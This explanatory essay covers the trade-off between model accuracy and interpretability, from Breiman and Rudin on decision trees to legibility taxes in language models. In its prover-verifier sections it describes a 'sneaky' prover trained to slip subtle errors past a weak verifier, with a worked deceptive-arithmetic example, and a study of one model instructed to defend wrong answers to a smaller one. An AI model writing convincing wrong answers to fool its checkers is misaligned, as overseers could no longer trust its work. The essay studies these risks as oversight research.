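*Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) is the best-known argument that accuracy and simplicity conflict. Much of its evidence came from decision trees, which Breiman had helped to develop. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether a patient is over 60, and each path through them ends in a prediction. Most people can read one. Breiman once showed a group of Colorado judges a tree that predicted delays in criminal cases. One question was whether the case came from a particular district, and Breiman overheard a judge say he had known the people there were dragging their feet.

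A random forest is much harder to read than a single decision tree. It consists of perhaps 100 trees, each built with some random choices about which facts to use, and it predicts whatever most of the trees predict. Breiman compared forests with single trees on ten datasets, and the forests made fewer errors on all ten, though the size of the gap varied.

| Task | Errors by a single tree | Errors by a forest |
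|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Letters of the alphabet | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

Breiman graded decision trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and random forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. He concluded that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors", and advised statisticians to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand the model.

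### Rudin's reply

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks this advice has done harm. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argues that complex methods often do no better than simple ones when the data are well prepared and have a clear structure and meaningful features. She also criticises a US defence research agency's chart that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain but has no units and no data behind it.

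One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A program called CORELS produced a list of three rules that was about as accurate on records from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. COMPAS uses over 130 facts about each person, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so this comparison doesn't show that three rules are as good as the best possible black box. But Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine learning methods predicted reoffending about as well as interpretable ones.

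Legibility can also improve accuracy by helping people find mistakes in the data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, including manhole fires and explosions, from records dating back to the nineteenth century. On any fixed version of the data, the methods differed in performance by at most 1%. Because the engineers could read the simpler models, they could point out false assumptions and errors in the dataset. Correcting these improved the predictions more than changing the method did.

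Rudin later answered Breiman directly. As Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points out, his single trees came from CART, a method published in 1984 that chooses questions one at a time without looking for the best whole tree. Newer programs look for the tree that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of end points)

If λ is 0.01, the program adds an end point only if doing so corrects at least 1% of the training cases. Computers can now find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes. Rudin also counts additive models as simple. These models score each fact separately and add up the scores, but each score can follow a curve. For example, the risk of rearrest can fall with age and then level off, which a linear model can't represent.

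So Breiman and Rudin partly disagree about what counts as a simple model. But Breiman had seen evidence for Rudin's view. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, told him that an additive scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception.

### Why there may be a simple model among the good ones

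Rudin's explanation of such results starts from another of Breiman's observations. If a statistician wants to predict something using only five of 30 variables, there are about 140,000 sets of five to choose from, and many of them typically give errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same events.

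Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one:

error(model) ≤ error(best model) + θ

Semenova, Rudin and Parr consider the set of models whose error rate is within a chosen margin of the best model's. If the best model is wrong 20% of the time and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 21% of the time. They argue that if the set is large, it probably contains a simple model.

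They begin with an artificial case of 100,000 models, of which 1,000 are good and 526 are simple. If the simple models are a random sample, the chance that none of them is good is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or half of one percent. If only 100 models are good, 5,156 must be simple for the chance to be about that low.

Real simple models are not a random sample, so another of their theorems uses two conditions instead: every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and a small change to a model changes its error only slightly. If the set is also large enough to contain several good models that are far apart, each will have a different good simple model nearby.

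The argument fails if any of these conditions does not hold. The simple models may all be far from the good ones, as straight lines are from a pattern that rises and then falls. A small change to a good model may sharply increase its error. Or there may be very few good models. Even when a good simple model exists, finding it can require an impractical amount of computation. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check directly whether the models that will do well on future cases include a simple one. They suggest looking for a simple model when very different methods reach about the same accuracy, though this indirect sign doesn't guarantee finding one.

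### Noise and the size of the gap

The Rashomon set is likely to be large when outcomes are noisy, meaning that the recorded facts don't fully determine them. Whether someone is arrested again, for example, may depend on whether they find a job next month. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains that noise leads to simpler models because it makes a model's error vary more from one sample to another, so a complex model that did well on its training data often does worse on new cases. An analyst who notices this will switch to a smaller family of simpler models, and a larger share of that family will be nearly as good as its best member. When the researchers added noise to real datasets, the trees that did best on held-out cases were shallower.

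Noise also makes the measured difference between two models smaller. Suppose a fraction ρ of yes-or-no outcomes are switched at random. A model that would have been wrong with probability e is now wrong with probability

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

If ρ is 30%, models with original error rates of 2% and 10% will have measured error rates of 30.8% and 34%, so the gap between them shrinks from 8 points to 3.2. If the outcomes are partly random, the smaller gap is the one that matters. But if clerks recorded 30% of the outcomes wrongly, the complex model is still 8 points better at predicting what happened, and the measured gap understates its advantage by more than half. An apparent tie on badly recorded data is therefore weak evidence that a simple model is as good.

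### Recent comparisons

Some recent tests find almost no gap between simple and complex models. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (September 2026) tested models on survey answers from 88,413 people. An explainable boosting machine, which is an additive model, scored 0.8430, where 1 is perfect. Four black boxes scored between 0.8430 and 0.8440. The additive model processed everyone in a tenth of a second, while the highest-scoring black box took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

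A wider comparison is less favourable to interpretable models. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods on 51 datasets. According to *Position* (2026), a paper about the evidence behind claims of record performance, 38 of these require sorting cases into classes and 13 require predicting a quantity. The table gives results for models tuned to each dataset, without combining several versions of a model.

| Model | Type | Rating | How much lower the best method's error was, on average |
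|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | Black box (many trees) | 1475 | 7.8% |
| TabM | Black box (neural network) | 1455 | 7.7% |
| LightGBM | Black box (many trees) | 1450 | 9.0% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Interpretable (additive) | 1236 | 15.0% |
| Linear model | Interpretable | 882 | 31.4% |

The ratings work like chess ratings. A gap of 239 points means CatBoost should beat the explainable boosting machine on about four datasets in five. The last column shows how much lower the best method's error was, as a percentage of the listed method's error. For example, 15% would mean the best method had an error of 8.5 where the listed method had 10.

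These results support Breiman's claim that the most accurate method is usually a black box, even for data in tables. But the additive model loses far less accuracy than the linear one, which supports Rudin's complaint that linear models are a poor test of what interpretable models can do. Whether the remaining loss matters depends on how the model is used. A bank might accept the loss to be able to find errors, while a company choosing which advertisement to show might not.

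An average is also a poor guide to results on a particular dataset. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting a quantity, explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for formulas were consistently among the best. For sorting cases into two classes, no method was reliably ahead, so users have to try several. Methods that searched for especially compact models took much longer to train.

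Black-box models are also still improving. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the neural network TabPFN-3 predicted loan defaults better than CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets. Older ties between simple and complex models in credit scoring, such as Hoadley's, may therefore no longer hold. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes an interpretable version of this kind of network, which makes each prediction a weighted average of past outcomes and performs about as well as existing models on 55 datasets. A user can see which past cases counted most, but a large network still computes the weights.

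### Images, language and proteins

No model that a person can read in full recognises images or writes text nearly as well as a large neural network. Rudin attributes this to the low noise in such tasks. Whether a picture contains a chair does not depend on chance, so a model can keep improving until it makes almost no errors, and many complicated patterns are worth learning.

Noise can't be the whole explanation, because the next word in a sentence is often very uncertain and large networks still predict it far better than simple models do. It also matters whether each input means something by itself, as a column headed "age" does. A single pixel doesn't, and a word's meaning depends on the words around it, so a model has to build useful features from thousands of these inputs before it can apply any simple rule. In a credit record, people have already built most of these features by deciding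 what to write down.

Protein structure is a similar case. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, and its shape depends on how distant parts of the chain interact. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind, predicted many of these shapes about as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them, which no short formula or small decision tree can do.

Part of a complex model can still be made legible. Rudin describes image networks that identify a bird by comparing its head or feathers with examples from the training pictures, and show the user which examples they matched. They were about as accurate as the ordinary networks her colleagues built them from. But nobody can read how the networks measure similarity, which they also learn from the data.

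### Two versions of Occam's razor

Rudin wants simple models because people can check them, and doesn't claim they are more likely to be true. In the 1990s the computer scientist Pedro Domingos distinguished these two reasons for preferring simplicity, which people often confuse, as two versions of Occam's razor (reproduced by the tutorial site Machine Learning Mastery). Under the first, we should choose the simpler of two models that do equally well on new cases, because simplicity is desirable in itself. Under the second, we should choose the simpler of two models that do equally well on the training data, because it will probably make fewer errors on new cases. Domingos accepted simplicity as a goal but rejected it as a general sign of accuracy.

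Early experiments gave him some support. In *Exploring the Decision Forest* (1994), Murphy and Pazzani generated every decision tree that perfectly fitted a set of training examples. Each example had five yes-or-no features, so there were 32 possible examples, and the rule to learn was "X, Y and Z, or A and B". In each of 100 trials, they used 20 examples for training and the other 12 for testing. Trees with five questions made fewer errors on average than trees with four, and trees with seven made fewer than trees with six. This is because no tree with fewer than eight questions can express the rule.

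This counts against always choosing the smallest tree, but not against every preference for smaller ones. Average error rose with tree size between seven and 16 questions. When Murphy and Pazzani picked two trees of different sizes at random, the smaller was more often the better. The smallest trees were the most accurate when the rule to learn involved only one or two features. Murphy later found that a preference for simplicity works well when the rule is simple and badly when it is complex, much as one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorems.

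Geoffrey Webb tested the idea differently in *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*. Webb started with decision trees from C4.5, a widely used program that stops adding questions once a tree fits the training data well enough. This leaves regions that contain no training examples, where the tree's prediction has little support. Webb's program added branches in these regions wherever similar examples suggested a different prediction. The larger trees gave the same answer as the originals on every training example but were, on average, more accurate on new ones.

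The result contradicts the claim that the simpler of two such trees is usually better. But Webb chose which branches to add using information about similar cases that C4.5 had ignored, and this information, rather than the extra size, is the likely reason for the improvement.

### Why very large networks don't simply memorise

Large neural networks look like a stronger objection to Occam's razor. They often predict new cases very well, even though they can have billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and often have more parameters than training examples. With so many parameters, one might expect them to fit noise, as a degree-19 polynomial does when it passes through all 20 points.

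The puzzle comes partly from measuring complexity by the number of parameters. The curve y = sin(ωx) has only one parameter, but with a large enough ω it can fit any pattern of ups and downs at suitably placed points. In a neural network, by contrast, many different parameter settings produce identical predictions. Reordering 40 units in one layer, along with their connections, gives about 8 × 10⁴⁷ such settings.

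A simple function tends to result from more parameter settings than a complex one does. For example, suppose a single unit has seven inputs, each 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and answers "yes" if the total is positive. If the seven weights and the constant are all negative, it always answers "no". With random signs, the chance of getting a unit that always answers "no" is therefore at least 1 in 256. Such a unit can compute about 8.4 billion different functions, so if they were all equally likely, the chance would be only about 1 in 8.4 billion.

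*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reports the same tendency in whole networks with seven inputs. These inputs allow about 3.4 × 10³⁸ functions, but networks with random parameters mostly computed ones with short descriptions. When training adjusts the parameters to fit the data, it is more likely to reach a function that many parameter settings produce. The networks made more errors on new cases when they had to learn a more complex function.

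In a 2025 journal article, Chris Mingard and colleagues examined how strong this preference has to be. The number of possible functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of description, so a network without a preference for short descriptions would almost always learn a complicated function. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), an earlier version of the article, argues that the preference is strong enough to cancel this growth. It also identifies unusual network settings in which the preference breaks down, so having many parameters is not enough to produce it. The experiments used small yes-or-no problems in which researchers can measure complexity, and the explanation is harder to test in a language model.

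Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that other kinds of model can behave in the same way. He recommends allowing very flexible models but giving them a mild preference for simpler solutions that fit the data. For example, a high-degree polynomial can work well if the fitting method penalises the higher powers.

Older theory can explain why this works. If a model's description takes K bits in a code chosen beforehand, then with probability at least 1 − δ

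error on new cases ≤ error on n training cases + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

This bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters. If a network with a billion parameters compresses to 10,000 bits and trains on a million examples, then with 95% confidence its error on new cases is at most 5.9 percentage points above its training error. But a network with a short description can still be hard to read, as very short programs can be.

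## Does training a model to give checkable answers make it less accurate?

A developer can train a large language model to write answers that somebody else can check, even though nobody can read the model itself the way they would read a small decision tree. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues measured how this training affects accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems. Their model solved about 80% of the problems when they trained it only to be correct, and about 60% when they also trained it to write checkable answers. The 20-point gap is their measure of the legibility tax.

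The word "tax" comes from *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a blog post by Leike (2022), one of Kirchner's coauthors. Leike defined an alignment tax as any disadvantage that comes from aligning an AI system, such as worse performance, more development work or a later release. He suggested measuring lost performance by the extra computation needed to make up for it. For example, the tax is 100% if a developer always has to generate two answers and keep the better one to match the unaligned model. A tax can also be negative, because training a model to behave well sometimes improves its scores. Leike didn't discuss legibility in the post, but Kirchner and colleagues applied his idea to it and measured the tax in lost accuracy rather than extra computation.

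### Completeness and soundness

The experiment borrows its definition of checkability from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier tests claims made by a powerful prover that it has no reason to trust. Let h(x) be the prover's solution to problem x, and let v be the verifier's verdict, which is 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". Kirchner and colleagues call the prover checkable if two conditions hold:

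- Completeness: for every problem x, h(x) is correct and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every prover s from the same family of models and every problem x, if s(x) is incorrect, then v(x, s(x)) = 0.

Soundness covers only provers from the same family because the aim is to decide whether to trust models of a certain size and design. A verifier can still be sound even if a far more capable model could fool it. Neural networks can't meet either condition perfectly, so the researchers looked for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that accepts most of its correct solutions and rarely accepts incorrect ones under a limited set of attacks.

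Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object to the first condition because it requires the prover to be right every time. A model that fails on hard problems would not count as checkable, even if it wrote flawless proofs for all the others. Their version requires only that the verifier accept every correct solution. This definition is better for measuring a legibility tax because it keeps accuracy separate from checkability.

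### The game

Cem Anil and colleagues introduced prover-verifier games in 2021, as *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes, and tried them on simple yes-or-no tasks. Kirchner and colleagues adapted the idea to problems where the model has to find a number and justify it. Their prover was a large model from the GPT-4 family, and their verifier was a much smaller model, typically trained with about a thousandth of the computation. Both had some training on human-written mathematics.

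The prover plays two roles, depending on its instructions. In the helpful role it should write a correct solution that the verifier accepts. In the sneaky role it should slip in a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and still get the solution accepted. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The researchers collect solutions to one half of the problems, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones, and train the verifier to score the correct ones higher.
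2. They train the prover on the other half by reinforcement learning, assigning it one of the roles at random each time. The reward depends on the verifier's score and on whether the answer is right.
3. They add the new solutions, including the sneaky ones that fooled the verifier, to the verifier's training data and begin again with fresh copies of both models.

A trick that worked in one round is therefore less likely to work in the next. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, gives an example. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly calculated Shawna's age as 9 but then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. By the third round, it calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. This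 arithmetic is right, so a reader has to go back to the question to notice that Shawna's age should have been 3 × 3.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the verifier commits first and the provers then respond as well as they can, the game's stable points are exactly the ones where completeness and soundness hold. If the verifier accepts even one incorrect solution, a sneaky prover that can write anything will use it, because a convincing wrong answer earns it the highest reward. The verifier then makes a mistake that a better verifier would have avoided, so the game can't be stable while such solutions exist. The proof assumes that provers can produce any output, which real models can't, and training isn't guaranteed to reach a stable point. The theorem therefore explains why the game is set up this way but doesn't predict how well it will work.

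The theorem also assumes that a solution that suits the role always earns a higher reward than one that doesn't. The reward that worked best in practice violates this assumption. It compares each solution's score with the average for several attempts at the same problem. An above-average solution gets its margin over the average as a reward if it suits the role, and the negative of that margin if it doesn't. Every other solution gets −1. The following scores are invented to show the effect on the helpful prover.

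| Solution | Verifier's score relative to the average | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Incorrect | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Correct | −0.3 | −1 |
| Incorrect | −0.7 | −1 |

In this setup, a wrong solution that the verifier rates slightly above average earns more than a correct one it rates below average. Kirchner and colleagues chose this to put being convincing ahead of being right. They also tried a reward that follows the theorem, in which a helpful solution's score counts only if the solution is correct. The sneaky and helpful provers then quickly developed different styles, and the researchers think the verifier could tell them apart by style without learning to find errors. They didn't test those solutions on people, so the size of the legibility tax under that reward is unknown.

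### What training only for correctness did

For comparison, the researchers trained the same prover on final answers alone. Its accuracy rose well above the checkable model's. Its solutions also became longer because it worked each problem in several ways. Late in training, they were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

The researchers then asked 75 people to judge solutions, allowing 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. Each person saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions in random order, worked for no more than four hours, and wasn't told which judgements were right. The researchers dropped four people who did no better than guessing and analysed 15,983 judgements. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness as on those from less heavily trained models. They also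 took longer to reach correct judgements on its solutions. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not solve reliably, where review is most needed.

People judged the checkable model's solutions more accurately and quickly from round to round. By the end, they judged them about as well as those of the model before this training, which had learned its style from human writing. The training used no human ratings, so making solutions easier for a small model to check also made them easier for people.

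The model trained to give checkable answers gained about half as much accuracy as the model trained for correctness alone. If their final accuracies were 60% and 80% respectively, as Kim and Lee report, the model must have started at around 40%. So checkability training improved both accuracy and legibility over its rounds, and the tax is the additional accuracy that training for correctness alone would have produced.

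The size of that tax depends partly on when the researchers stopped training the correctness-only model. An earlier version would have been less accurate but easier to read, and they say they know of no principled way to choose the stopping point. The 20-point gap is therefore between two particular models. An intermediate version of the correctness-only model might have matched the checkable model's accuracy and been nearly as legible.

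The 45-second limit also means that the test partly measures length, because a long solution is harder to finish in time whether or not it is clear. The researchers needed both a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem, so in each round they left out about a third of the problems, which the model had gotten right every time or wrong every time in 128 attempts. The results therefore show how people do on problems of medium difficulty for the model.

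### The flawed pilot

In the main test, people saw solutions from the helpful prover, so the errors were not meant to mislead them. The evidence about deliberately misleading solutions comes from an earlier pilot with only ten people, who had a minute for each solution. They became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds, perhaps because the errors became subtler.

But they saw the rounds in order over about a month, so they may have been getting tired. Practice could have had the opposite effect and hidden some of the decline. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge these design flaws and say which results depend on the pilot. These are the human results for the sneaky solutions, for a verifier as large as the prover, and for a version of the game without a sneaky role, in which the prover only tried to get a high score. People showed no significant improvement on solutions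 from that version.

The method is meant to protect people from convincing errors, but the better of the two human tests didn't include any that a model had written to deceive. The verifiers did become more robust. When the researchers attacked them with new provers trained only in the sneaky role, the provers generally needed more training to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. This is evidence that soundness improved against some attacks by models of this kind when the judge is a small model.

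Newer models resist some deception without this training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the right answers to graduate-level science questions and told it to defend wrong ones to a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%), and in 18 of 198 (9.1%) when Sonnet was also told that it was addressing a smaller model and should keep up a convincing defence. Sonnet was following instructions, though, and a prover trained against a particular verifier may do considerably better because it can discover the verifier's weaknesses by trial and error.

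### How weak the verifier should be

The outcome depends on the verifier's size. Training went much the same way for verifiers built with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computation, but it failed for one built with a ten-thousandth. In one sample from the failed training, the prover filled its solution to the problem about Shawna's father with phrases about introducing useful notation, and concluded that he was "385 dollars". This verifier probably couldn't follow the mathematics at all, so the prover learned whatever happened to raise its score.

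By contrast, when the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier did not become harder to fool in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier very like itself. They also note that they tuned the settings for only one size of verifier, so better settings might have improved the results for the others.

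Larger verifiers were otherwise more secure. After the first round, no attack succeeded within the time allowed against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computation, while some attacks kept working for several rounds against one with a thousandth. But developers can't choose a verifier's size by robustness alone, because a strong verifier can follow solutions that people can't, so it puts less pressure on the prover to write clearly. The legibility tax therefore depends on the reader the model has to write for.

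### The need for an answer key

Each round uses known answers, first to train the verifier and then to reward the prover. School math problems have known answers, but legal arguments and research plans usually don't. The researchers hope that a model trained to write checkable solutions in subjects with known answers would also write them in other subjects, but they couldn't test this because they used only one set of problems.

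Matching an answer key also doesn't guarantee that the argument is sound, because a solution with two errors that cancel out still counts as correct. Some correct answers have no checkable justification in words. People recognise faces easily, for example, but can hardly explain how they know whose face it is. Requiring a written argument in such cases could rule out correct answers without making the remaining ones any safer.

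### Why accuracy fell

Kirchner and colleagues think their estimate of the tax may be too pessimistic, because the prover had to use the same text as its working and as its explanation to the verifier. Solving a problem twice and comparing the results can catch mistakes, but it makes the explanation confusing. The model trained only for correctness was free to do this, while the one trained to be checkable lost reward if it lowered the verifier's score. Kim and Lee also suspect that combining these aims contributes to the tax, and that the lack of any private working before the proof is a separate cause. Both teams propose having a second model rewrite the finished solution.

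The two roles may also have interfered with each other. The helpful and sneaky provers are a single model with different instructions, so training it to write wrong answers also changes the model that has to write right ones. Kirchner and colleagues noticed that the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, and suggest this interference as a reason. If they are right, part of the legibility tax comes from using one model for both roles and has nothing to do with legibility. The reward may also contribute, since it can favour a convincing wrong solution over an unconvincing right one. The experiment didn't vary any of these factors separately while measuring the tax, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

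Studies of output formats offer indirect evidence about how a lack of room to think affects accuracy. Programs often need a model's answer in a rigid layout such as JSON, which puts each piece of information in a labelled field. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) asked models to solve hard competition mathematics problems either freely or inside a detailed JSON form.

| Model | Free working | JSON form | Free working first, then JSON |
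|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 88.7% | 94.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 52.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 34.3% | 56.7% |

The last column comes from separate runs, so small differences between it and the others mean little. Letting the weaker models work freely before filling in the form recovered at least 80% of the accuracy they had lost. Haiku lost accuracy mostly because it ran out of space before it finished. GPT-4o-mini lost about as much even with four times the space, so for that model the form itself seems to have interfered with the reasoning. On grade-school problems, which all four of Fan's models found easy, JSON changed accuracy by at most four points.

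Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found a similar pattern in six models with downloadable weights. Asking for the format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and using software to force the output to follow it exactly lowered them by another 1.6. Separating the reasoning from the formatting again recovered most of the loss. Three of the four commercial models they tested lost nothing on average when asked for the format. One of the three was Haiku 4.5, which lost 36 points in Fan's test. Fan used only the hardest problems and a long form with many required fields, which probably explains much of the difference.

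These studies make it plausible that a demand on a model's writing reduces its accuracy more when the problem is already near the limit of its ability, although a JSON form isn't a legible proof and the studies changed only the instructions given to already trained models. The model in OpenAI's experiment began by solving fewer than half of its problems. Current models solve the same problems easily and usually reason at length before answering, so the 20-point gap is a poor guide to how much accuracy they would lose on school mathematics if trained to give checkable answers. It may be a better guide to the loss on problems they can barely solve.

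### Later experiments

Kim and Lee came closest to a replication when they ran a similar game as a baseline for their own method. Their prover was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, their verifier was a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the problems again came from school mathematics.

| | Before training | Checkable | Correctness only | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | about 40% | about 60% | about 80% | about half |
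| Kim and Lee | 9.6% | 22.3% | 57.0% | about a quarter |

The loss of accuracy therefore appeared again with different models, and it was larger. The larger figure calls for caution because Kim and Lee show only two rounds of this game, and in OpenAI's experiment the prover's accuracy kept rising in later rounds. Kim and Lee's verifier was also much closer to the prover in size than OpenAI's was. They didn't test the solutions on people, so their result confirms the loss of accuracy but doesn't show how much legibility was gained.

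Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, looked for the same trade-off across existing models. They gave weak models the opening parts of reasoning written by 12 stronger ones and recorded how often the weak models then reached the right answer. Reasoning from the more accurate strong models tended to help less, but the correlation was modest (−0.39) and there were clear exceptions. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, was among the four most accurate models, and its reasoning helped the most. The strong models' developers had mostly trained them to get the right answer, so the pattern may show what happens when models aren't trained for legibility, but it doesn't show how much accuracy they would lose if they were.

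One recent experiment found that checkability can improve accuracy. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained models on logic puzzles in which the model has to state each step's premises, its conclusion and the rule that connects them. Suppose managers and engineers both have access, and Alex is an engineer. A model may wrongly conclude that Alex has no access because Alex isn't a manager. To catch such errors, a program tests whether the premises could all be true while the conclusion is false. If so, the step fails, and later steps can't rely on it. The training rewards valid steps as well as right answers.

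On the harder puzzles, a version of Qwen2.5 trained this way got 44.9% right, compared with 37.9% when the researchers left out the step checks but kept the rest of the training. Qwen3, which was already good at the puzzles, got 92.6% with the checks and 90.3% without them. The checks also made the proofs more reliable, raising the share of Qwen3's steps on these puzzles that correctly followed the stated rules from 57.7% to 90.2%.

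Several suspected causes of lost accuracy are absent here. The model can write freely before it begins the formal steps, nobody trains it to deceive, and the checker is an exact program that style can't influence. The checks also identify which step went wrong, which an answer key can't do. Zhang and colleagues didn't set out to test these explanations, so one can't tell which matters most. They also didn't ask whether people found the proofs easier to follow, and their puzzles give the premises in logical notation, which few real problems do. Still, their result shows that training for checkable answers doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

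### When the tax is worth paying

A less accurate model can leave its users with fewer mistakes if they can tell which of its answers are wrong. In the following example, the accuracies match those of OpenAI's experiment, but the reviewers' pass rates are invented. Solver A is trained only for correctness and gets 800 of 1,000 problems right. Solver B is trained to give checkable answers and gets 600 right. Reviewers look at every answer and decide whether to use it.

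| | Solver A | Solver B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 800 | 600 |
| Share of correct answers that reviewers pass | 75% | 92% |
| Correct answers passed | 600 | 552 |
| Incorrect answers | 200 | 400 |
| Share of incorrect answers that reviewers pass | 40% | 10% |
| Incorrect answers passed | 80 | 40 |

A solves 200 more problems than B, but reviewers accept only 48 more correct answers from A, because they reject 200 of its correct solutions that they can't follow. They also accept twice as many wrong answers from A as from B. Of the accepted answers, 11.8% of A's are wrong, compared with 6.8% of B's.

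Suppose each correct answer that passes is worth g, each error that passes costs c, and a rejected answer is worth nothing. B is the better choice if

552g − 40c > 600g − 80c

which simplifies to c > 1.2g. For homework hints, a wrong answer may do less harm than a right one does good, and A would be better. For drug doses or bridge loads, one error could easily outweigh many correct answers.

The conclusion depends on how well the reviewers check answers. If they had more time and passed 90% of A's correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones, A would deliver 720 correct answers and 40 errors. That is as many errors as B and 168 more correct answers, so A would be better however harmful an error is. A would also be better if nobody reviewed the answers, or if a program could check every answer perfectly, because A is right more often. Giving up some accuracy for legibility makes sense when people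 check the work but can't check it thoroughly.

Commercial pressure may push developers away from the choice that suits their users. Leike argued that in a competitive market even a 10% performance tax could be prohibitive, because customers can easily switch to a rival's model. He thought a much heavier tax, perhaps ten or a hundred times the computation, could be acceptable for AI systems doing safety research, because that work doesn't have to compete for customers.

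## Does requiring readable reasoning make a model less accurate?

OpenAI's prover-verifier experiment measured how making finished solutions checkable affects accuracy. Requiring a readable reasoning trace could reduce accuracy more, because the model uses the trace to work out its answer. Each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so limiting the words also limits the calculation. But models learn mostly from text that people wrote for other people, so they may reason best in readable text.

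In experiments, requiring a model to reason in English or Chinese had small, mixed effects on accuracy, while requiring most other languages caused larger losses on hard problems. Developers can get more informative reasoning by using more computation instead of giving up accuracy.

### DeepSeek's language reward

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran into this problem while developing its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company first trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for answering correctly and for marking where its reasoning began and ended. The developers left out examples of human reasoning because they suspected that these would limit what the model could discover. During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning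 was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

For R1 itself, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

DeepSeek added a second reward to the one for right answers, equal to the share of words in the reasoning trace that are in the target language. If the target language is English, a trace with 950 English words out of 1,000 earns an extra 0.95.

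To measure the effect of the language-consistency reward, DeepSeek trained a model with 7 billion parameters both with and without it. The reward kept the language of the traces consistent, whereas the model trained without it mixed languages more and more as training went on. Mathematics scores were comparable, but coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer reasoning they can read.

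This test is nearly ideal because only the reward differed. But it covered one small model, and staying in one language is a weak form of readability, since a trace written entirely in English can still be impossible to follow.

DeepSeek's scores for R1 at different stages of training seem to show a much larger loss of accuracy. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and the Codeforces rating measures skill in programming contests.

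| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after studying readable examples | R1 after reinforcement learning with the language reward | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 2029 |

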